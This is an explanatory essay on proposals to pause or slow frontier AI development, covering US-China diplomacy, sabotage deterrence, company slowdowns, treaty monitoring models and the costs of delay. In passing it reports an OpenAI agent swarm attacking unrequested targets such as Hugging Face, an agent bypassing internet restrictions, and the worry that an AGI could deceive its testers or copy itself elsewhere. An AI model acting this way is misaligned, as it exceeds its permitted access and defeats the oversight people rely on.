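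Its weakness is that it needs a lead long enough to be useful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei's company is one of the competitors, but his figure is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate from the start of the year that Chinese models had lagged by seven months on average since 2023.

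McAleese guesses that safety research removes one percentage point of AI risk each year, so a leader that used up a six-month lead by pausing now would reduce the risk by only half a point. Bostrom expects much faster safety progress once researchers have a system capable of AGI to study, so the same six months might reduce the risk far more if the leader saved them until then.

A government moratorium would stop every company in one country, so no company would lose business to a domestic competitor by complying. The moratorium would need a law and an agency able to enforce it. But foreign developers could continue, and Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would push AI into military projects, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work. Governments could instead allow development once a system meets certain safety standards. Bostrom thinks this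 might be better in theory, but that sensible standards could be hard to write precisely enough.

An international prohibition could deal with both foreign competitors and military exemptions. Every country able to build superintelligence would have to agree to it, and inspectors would have to be able to verify compliance. It would fail if a member ran a secret programme or the least cooperative states stayed out. It could also cause a conflict if one country wrongly accused another of cheating.

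Bostrom also describes a more modest agreement for a close race. The United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors might confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. This requires the least trust of the agreements considered here, because an idle data centre is easy to check and a government that misjudged its rival would lose only a few months.

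### Threatening to disable a rival's project

If governments can't agree to stop, they might still deter each other from going ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state would act to stop a rival's bid for total dominance through AI. It could first spy on the project, then secretly sabotage a training run, then openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. The three thought MAIM already described the situation between the major powers, since each can make these threats.

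MAIM lowers the expected reward for building alone, which was 4.5 in the 5 per cent example. If successful sabotage replaces that reward with a loss of 5, building alone stops being worthwhile once sabotage succeeds more than about 47 per cent of the time. Deterrence can therefore work between governments that do not expect a catastrophe, as long as each fears being dominated by the other. A treaty can do this only if it also changes what each side gains by cheating.

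Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and largely out of sight, so a government may not know when its rival has gone too far. Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it, particularly if the developers have already copied the model elsewhere.

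Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need a perfectly clear line. This is true of some threats, since states often leave red lines vague on purpose. But one obvious place to draw the line is where AI takes over AI research, and Amodei describes that as a broad spectrum in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). At one end, a company uses AI to filter its training data, as many have done for years. At the other, an AI builds its successor, and that successor builds another, with no human involved. A rival government would have to judge from outside how far along the spectrum a company had moved.

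The threat of sabotage also encourages developers to hide and protect their projects, making them harder to inspect. If each side expects to be sabotaged, it has a reason to strike first. MAIM may be useful as a last resort to back up an agreement, much like the Protective Actions in the MIRI draft. But if it replaces an agreement, it depends on two nuclear powers correctly interpreting each other's secret projects.

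### How the companies slowed down in 2026

People often report support for slowing AI as support for a pause or ban, though a slowdown would let development continue at a lower rate. In June 2026 Anthropic called for an option to pause, which commits nobody to using it. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on new AI data centres, which would let companies keep training models in existing ones.

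In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower progress in AI's abilities but said that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate AI research and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

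Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other developers, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). By then OpenAI had paused one type of training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Later in September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training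 of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) calls this a "six-week pause", but reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the lost time. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

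Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop later ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. His figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

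| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one model's main training | 2–3 days before dangerous abilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research |
| 60–90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months before AI fully automates AI research |

A company can make a considerable commercial sacrifice without slowing AI much. The six-week delay achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks his model somewhat underestimates the effect, but even a delay several times his estimate would be short.

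Competitors also limit what one company can do. Google has released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei concedes that companies can't solve this alone, since some agreements to slow down together would be legally difficult without government help. His proposed law would apply only to frontier developers and would let regulators block a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

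### The dispute over an American pause

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Only the first reason would disappear if China stopped too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, he disagrees with treaty advocates mainly about whether China can be persuaded, but if he wouldn't, no assurance about China could change his mind. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would still oppose a full pause.

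Lifland would pause AI research and development in the United States as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The initial pause would signal that the United States was willing to stop. In an assurance game, each government needs that evidence from the other, and giving up part of a lead is more convincing than a speech because a government that only wanted to win would be reluctant to do it.

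Whether this is better than Amodei's plan depends largely on how long alignment will take. If one or two more years are enough, American companies could get much of that time by using up their lead, and restrictions on selling advanced chips to China might lengthen that lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. The American lead is shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Nobody has good evidence about how long alignment will take, but a plan that works only if it takes one or two years leaves little room for error.

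### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one uses the term "AI". The two sides would "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November.

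Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

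This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the new promise restricts only how armed forces use AI, so a country could keep it and still train larger, more capable models every month.

On the day he met Xi, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, or anything that would stifle it. He also called the technology "almost completely good", though he said some bad elements needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Amodei welcomed it because it encourages companies to admit outside evaluators, but it does not require anyone to slow down.

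In its official statements, China supports international rules more readily, but it does not call for a halt. In July Xi urged countries to share the benefits of open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, and warned that unequal access could cause "new historical injustices". The Chinese government's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes both exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt the supply of components. China could easily see a halt enforced through American control of chips as an example of both.

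Chips are also the main source of friction. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say new American restrictions on selling AI chips to China threaten the improvement in relations. Amodei wants to keep these restrictions while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. The two aims can be pursued together, because the restrictions help to preserve the lead that makes an American slowdown possible, and the United States could offer to relax some of them in return for inspections. But they also give China a reason to suspect that American talk of safety is a way to keep it behind. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

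### Why belief in the danger is the main obstacle

A halt requires governments to believe in the danger, trust each other enough, and have the technical means to check compliance. Those means are mostly good enough for a short pause in large training runs, but not for a long halt that includes research.

Rival governments have little trust in each other, but a short pause doesn't need much if both consider the risk high enough. On the payoffs above, two governments that put the risk at 20 per cent would each stop if they thought the other was only 40 per cent likely to stop too. Visits to idle data centres could probably provide that much confidence. If both put the risk at 5 per cent, each would do better to build even if it were certain the other had stopped.

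The main obstacle at present is what governments believe about the risk. Trump does not talk as if he thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, and Xi calls for human control of AI while planning to spread the technology as widely as possible. Experts disagree enough to support either a relaxed or a worried government. A government as relaxed as the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would probably see the decision to stop as a prisoner's dilemma, while one as worried as the typical respondent to the 2026 summit survey would probably see it as an assurance game.

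Public statements are imperfect evidence of what governments believe. A government that privately feared superintelligence would still keep building it if it expected its rival to do so, and might praise the technology in public. In that case, the main obstacle to stopping would be distrust. Such a government would have good reason to announce that it would stop if its rival did, and to pay for inspection methods that could check whether the rival had stopped. Trump and Xi have so far agreed to report accidents and to keep people involved in military decisions. Both measures would be useful even to governments that had no intention of stopping.

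## How long a pause could hold, and how it would end

If the United States and China agreed to stop training larger models, the agreement would become harder to enforce every year. Unless it restricted chips and research too, chips would get cheaper and more numerous, and better methods would reduce the number needed to train a given model.

### A danger that needs fewer chips each year

According to an estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. The smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks at the same rate. Over five years it shrinks by a factor of

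3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. Training it within a year requires about 80,000 H100s, and a cluster that size is hard to hide. Two years later, the same model would need about 9,000, slightly below the size that satellites are known to detect. After five years it would need about 330, which would fit in a few shipping containers. If the requirement kept falling, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train it. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor those, and thinks it would be wrong to try.

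Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Governments could anticipate a steady decline in computing needs and tighten the rules, but a jump might give them little warning. Methods unlike today's neural networks might reduce the computing power needed much further.

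If the MIRI draft's restrictions on research slowed progress to a tenth of its present pace, the size of cluster that needs monitoring would shrink only 1.7-fold in five years. At half the present pace, it would shrink nearly sixteenfold. Making the legal training limit ten times stricter would offset only about two years of progress at the present pace. How long a pause can hold therefore depends more on whether governments can slow research than on the limit they start with.

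### Why an agreement weakens as chips accumulate

Even if methods stood still, a growing stock of chips would strain an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader's methods. In the main example, copying provides 81 per cent of its progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs twelve months to catch up instead of six.

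During a joint pause neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more of it to use. A programme started at the beginning of the pause needs twelve months to catch the leader. One started a year later needs 8.6 months, and one started after two years needs 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would find the first programme before it caught up, but not the later ones.

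Would both governments pay for enough monitoring to prevent this? In the example, each gets 2.5 if both pause, before paying for monitoring, and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances without being stopped gets 3.2, and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1. Let p be the chance of catching a cheat in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

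p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which requires p to be at least 32 per cent.

Inspectors make discoveries at random, at an average rate of m a month, so their chance of catching a programme within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For a 32 per cent chance, m must be 0.383/w, so it has to double if a secret programme needs half as long. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a loss of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from pausing together and from racing.

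| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when a secret programme needs 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither government would think the pause worthwhile.

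The conclusion that agreements weaken as computing power grows is much more reliable than the date. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of national values behind the payoffs, and changing the assumptions shifts the date substantially.

| Assumption | Last month in which the pause is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
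| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never worth starting |

The model stops at 31.8 because, after that point in the three-year pause it assumes, the planned restart would come before a secret programme could catch up. Shared safety research extends the pause by making a joint pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides.

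A 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but 68 per cent of attempts would still succeed, which is far too many if one success could kill everyone. Cutting the success rate to 10 per cent would cost each country about 5.2 even at the start of the pause, more than three times what it is willing to pay.

The model also assumes that each country would like to cheat if it could get away with it. Governments that feared superintelligence enough to be in an assurance game would need less deterring. But fear can also weaken deterrence, because a government that dreads a race may stay paused even after it catches its rival cheating. When Gan uses the model's own 80 per cent chance of catastrophe from a race, the threat to resume isn't believable until safety research has made racing less dangerous. The agreement then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

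### The five-year pause in Plan A

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer pause. Under its Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and research would be open to scrutiny.

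Five years is more than three times the length of the pause in the main example, and by 2035 the two countries might be more evenly matched. Gan has a separate formula for rivals with equal abilities and equal computing power. If a secret programme had to make what is now a year's progress to gain a decisive lead, the pause would be worth its cost for 12.4 months. After four years, under the same formula, a cheat would need just over one month to gain that lead. The cost of enough monitoring would then be nearly 10, compared with a benefit of 1.5.

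Plan A would therefore need much cheaper monitoring or much slower growth in computing power. The six years between the agreement and the pause would give engineers time to improve inspection. Stopping the growth of computing power would help even more, because in the model, if neither country added any, a secret programme would take as long in the fifth year as in the first. The countries could also require faster detection each year or plan an earlier restart. All these figures assume that AI methods stop improving during the pause, so any secret research progress would shorten it.

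### What happens at the restart

A pause can also leave an overhang, meaning chips or methods that pile up unused and allow a sudden jump when the pause ends. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose pointed out that most pause proposals did not cover hardware research, which has many other uses. If the computing power a given sum buys kept doubling every two and a half years, it would grow sixteenfold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Developers could use all of that added power as soon as the pause ended.

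Belrose thinks sudden jumps in capability cause almost all the danger from misaligned AI. When models improve gradually, researchers can find faults in each one and use it to help check the next. A large jump would leave them little time to correct mistakes, and the last well-tested model might be too weak to help check the new one.

Suppose a five-year pause stops all training of new general-purpose models but nothing else. Chips become four times better value, and methods improve 243-fold at the present rate. On the day the pause ends, the same budget can achieve

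4 × 243 = 972

times as much training as before. Without a pause, developers would have made the same progress at about fourfold a year, with new models to study along the way. If the pause also stopped work on chips and methods, the same budget would achieve no more than it had five years earlier, and progress could resume at its old pace.

Most of the overhang in this example comes from better methods. A limit that allowed smaller training runs would let some of that improvement appear in new models during the pause. This would make the jump at the end smaller, but it would also reduce the pause's effect.

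Stopping only the improvement of methods could also backfire. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that this can make later progress more explosive if AI is close to being able to do AI research. Investment and hardware would keep growing during the pause, so once AI could do the research, developers could start with many more AI systems working on it.

The number of chips matters too, and the MIRI draft would let monitored factories keep making them. Computing power that doubled every six months would grow about a thousandfold in five years. A pause would probably reduce chip orders, since nobody could use the chips for the largest training runs, but people would still want them to run existing models.

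Governments could release an overhang slowly by raising the training limit in steps. At the usual step size, a 972-fold jump would take about five more years. Belrose objects that the computing power that developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. She also doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule, especially if countries outside the agreement were catching up.

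Overhang is a strong objection to a pause that stops only the largest training runs, but a much weaker one to a pause that also covers chips and research. Because research is so hard to check, the pause that best avoids an overhang is also the hardest to enforce.

### Pausing now or just before deployment

Bostrom proposes that developers move quickly to AGI and then wait a short time before deploying it, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Until AGI exists, he argues, safety researchers have to work without the system that matters most. With it, they could test it under controlled conditions, change it, and perhaps use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects safety research to advance very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, at roughly its pre-AGI pace for several years after that, and then very slowly.

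On this view, waiting helps most just after the system is finished. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI carries a 20 per cent risk when it is ready, that three months of study halve the risk, and that another year halves it again. A fifteen-month pause at that point would cut the risk to 5 per cent. A pause of the same length earlier, when research removed a tenth of the risk each year, would cut it only to about 17.5 per cent. In many of Bostrom's scenarios the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and in some it is worth reaching AGI sooner to start studying the finished system. His model also counts the people who would die during the wait, which favours shorter pauses.

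Bostrom adds that an early pause could use up political support. People might decide that it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Belrose objected to pausing in 2023 partly because of the timing. Researchers would have had nothing stronger than GPT-4 to study, and she thought developers could already align that model pretty well.

MIRI considers it too dangerous to wait until the last moment to pause, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, and developers might go too far. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would also have to control how people ran it. During the wait, chips would spread and governments might build large secret data centres, which MIRI thought in 2025 probably did not yet exist. Plan A leaves six years between its agreement in 2029 and its pause in 2035. If methods kept improving at the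 present rate over those years, the computing power needed for a given model would fall another 729-fold.

A late pause also depends on keeping the finished system under control while researchers study it. If the system could deceive its testers or copy itself elsewhere, the fifteen months of rapid progress might never happen. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like this, so for them Bostrom's best moment to pause would be too late. The disagreement is largely about whether the first AGI will be weak or cooperative enough to study safely.

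Governments could register chips, train inspectors and test monitoring equipment now, without first agreeing on when a pause should begin. A late pause would need these preparations more than an early one, because it would have to start quickly and a violation would take less time to become dangerous.

How long the pause should last is even less certain. In Gan's model, a race at full speed ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. A joint pause of one year reduces this to 27 per cent, two years to 7 per cent and three years to 2.3 per cent, but a fourth year lowers it only to 1.5 per cent. These gains assume that a year of ordinary safety research removes about 64 per cent of the danger at every later stage, and that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't, a two-year pause still leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe.

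MIRI thinks a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk compared with a race, but might not be long enough. It therefore wants an agreement that could last for decades but that world leaders could end sooner if a shorter halt proved sufficient.

### Deciding when it is safe to resume

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None of them set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover countries that want to leave early. An AI pause would need terms for both early withdrawal and a planned end, since most of its supporters want development to resume eventually.

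Those conditions depend on why governments paused. If they mainly feared losing control of AI, they might require researchers to explain a capable model's behaviour completely, or to prove mathematical limits on what it can do. If they feared misuse, they might require models to withstand determined attackers. Finke describes one test in which people spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to answer ten harmful requests, and nobody succeeded on all ten. In an open challenge, several people managed it within five days. If governments also worried about unemployment, they might want each country to publish a plan for it before development resumed.

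Every added objective makes the pause harder to end. MIRI suggests that ending it should require an alignment field with years of success, agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global AI project under international monitoring. If solving unemployment were also a condition, a government worried only about alignment could find its AI industry still paused because other countries had not met it.

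The table gives Finke's grades for how well each condition tracks the real danger and how easily governments could verify it, along with its main weakness.

| Condition for ending or relaxing the pause | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers prepare for the date and lobby against renewal |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone who wants the pause to continue can cause an incident |
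| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | A country whose membership is required can hold out |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Governments and experts may disagree about what is enough |
| No stated condition | Medium | High | The pause may outlast the danger |

A long period without incidents would be weak evidence, because it would show only that the permitted models were safe. Tests of the next model would be more relevant but could still mislead. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. Five tests would then do little to distinguish a system with a 10 per cent risk, which would pass them all 59 per cent of the time, from one with a 20 per cent risk, which would do so 33 per cent of the time.

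Finke recommends a five-year agreement that leaves the final condition open and sets up an organisation to work out when development can safely resume. The organisation would propose conditions, which would apply only if governments accepted them. If governments still hadn't agreed after five years, they could extend the pause by two years or end it.

This arrangement keeps experts from imposing their own view of acceptable risk on governments, but it makes the outcome depend on what happens when governments disagree. A single government can end a pause that requires unanimous renewal, or indefinitely prolong one that requires unanimous agreement to end. Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, either the United States or China could presumably block any loosening of the limits. People who most fear superintelligence should prefer that rule to Finke's, which better suits those who most fear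 losing its benefits.

Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. That is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips to compete. If no such country existed, he would leave the clause out, because withdrawals from past treaties have caused serious disputes. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and many countries still don't recognise North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

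### Ending too early, or never

Rivals could force an end to a pause before researchers had made AI safe. As Belrose points out, progress in countries outside the agreement would create a deadline, and the closer those countries came to catching up, the harder it would be to restart gradually. Members might also leave because monitoring became too expensive or they suspected each other of cheating.

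A pause could just as easily become permanent. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett considers a rule that companies must prove their systems safe before releasing them. Many people worry that an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. Barnett doubts that anyone could meet such a standard for decades, or perhaps even centuries, without a great advance in understanding how models work. A longer pause would also create a larger overhang, which would make restarting more dangerous and give governments another reason to wait. Bostrom likewise warns that a pause presented as a brief moratorium could become permanent without anyone formally deciding that it should.

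Raising the limit in small steps would reduce both problems. Before each step, governments would need evidence only about slightly stronger models, not proof that superintelligence was safe. Researchers could then study those models before the next step. Finke expects the limit to rise this way. The main drawback is that some steps can't be reversed. Governments could lower the limit after a bad result, but they couldn't recall a model that someone had already copied.

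## What a halt would cost, and whom

A halt would delay any benefits of advanced AI, and some people would die before the halt ended. Bostrom tried to measure this loss in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths.

Bostrom's calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. The impersonal view also counts possible future people whose existence depends on our choices. He left that view for later work, which he says he may never do. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

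### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties. That is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

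(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest tolerable risk would be 33 per cent. The result also depends on how much people value the distant future. If each year counts 3 per cent less than the year before, the 40 years are worth about 18 years of life now and the 1,400 years only about 33. The tolerable risk then falls from 97 to about 44 per cent.

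### How long existing people should wait

Bostrom next allows people to delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 per cent), m₁ the chance afterwards (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk of a failed launch. Average life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

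(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the best moment comes when the risk falls to 19 per cent. A risk that starts at 50 per cent takes 9.4 years to fall that far.

This rule is nearly the same as the one in the 2021 timing model, but it uses an individual's chance of dying instead of humanity's. At the same pace of research and a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the acceptable risk in the earlier model was about 1 per cent, and reducing the risk from 50 per cent to that level would take nearly 40 years. People who agree about the danger and the speed of research can therefore disagree by decades about when to launch, depending on whether they are trying to prevent individual deaths or human extinction.

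The table shows how the best delay changes as Bostrom adds three further assumptions. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 80%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | No delay |
| Each future year counts 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 29.1 years |
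| Life after success is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | No delay |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting because it shrinks the value of living for centuries but hardly changes the value of the next few years. The prospect of a better life after success favours launching sooner. Risk aversion also favours waiting. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, and Bostrom uses estimates from health economics to represent this reluctance.

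The pace of research matters at least as much. If it removed half of the remaining risk each year, the best delay from a 50 per cent risk would be between three and four years in every row, because the work would soon be done. If research achieved nothing, waiting would be pointless, and under the first row's assumptions people should launch at once even at a risk of 95 per cent. (For a 95 per cent risk that falls 1 per cent a year, the paper prints a best delay of 14.3 years, but its own formula gives about 31.)

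Under all three assumptions, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 21 per cent.

The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes everyone has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. The true number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.75 per cent of the population, because most people now alive are fairly young. With a rate of 0.75 per cent, the formula's best delay in the 9.4-year case rises to about 20 years. That is too long, because people's chance of dying would rise as they aged, so the best delay is somewhere between 9.4 and 20 years.

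### Objections to the calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of making a case for rushing that he can later disown. Häggström expects Bostrom to reply to anyone who calls the conclusions reckless that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which questions they study first, especially if there may be no time for the rest.

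Häggström also argues that the calculation leaves out what most people want. Many people care about future generations, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

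Bostrom has answered similar complaints from another critic. He does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He conceded that people might well quote the paper misleadingly. He also pointed out that a patient who makes the final decision about an operation can still use an analysis of the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery makes the decision look more private than it is, because whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's life, not only their own.

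Another critic objects to the 97 per cent figure. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the simple model, it would therefore also be worth killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that abhorrent, and the critic argues that a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

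Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only what happens to average life expectancy, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He added the later models because the simple one leaves so much out. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and letting technology continue, even if the numbers are the same. The critic answered that very high risks are also acceptable under the later models. For example, if a 50 per cent risk falls by a twentieth each year, average life expectancy is highest when people launch once it reaches 32 per cent.

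A modest concern for future generations changes the advice a good deal. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations, they could wait about 20 years in the 9.4-year case, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19. Bostrom's results are therefore a poor guide for anyone whose view is mostly but not entirely person-affecting.

Several readers complained that he barely examines the chance of extending life without superintelligence. He does calculate how longer lives would change the best length of a pause. In one scenario, AGI is ready now and carries a 50 per cent risk, and the best pause before deployment is 1.3 years. If medicine had already reduced everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy young adult, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3. But he never estimates how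 likely such an advance is, so his main results in effect assume that it won't happen.

He replied that longevity research has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. He sees this as another reason to pause late. It is also a reason to keep medical AI running during an earlier pause, which some proposals would allow.

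### Counting future generations

Bostrom's best-known work on this subject, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), takes the impersonal view. He argued that a civilisation able to settle other star systems could support a vast number of people, so every year of delay forgoes an enormous number of good lives. Still, he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. If such a civilisation could last a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of its existence, far longer than any delay people are likely to choose.

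In his 2026 paper, Bostrom summarises the result as showing that even very long delays can in theory be best if they reduce existential risk. In practice, the background risk of other catastrophes sets a much shorter limit. At 0.1 per cent a year, one would almost certainly occur before a ten-million-year delay ended.

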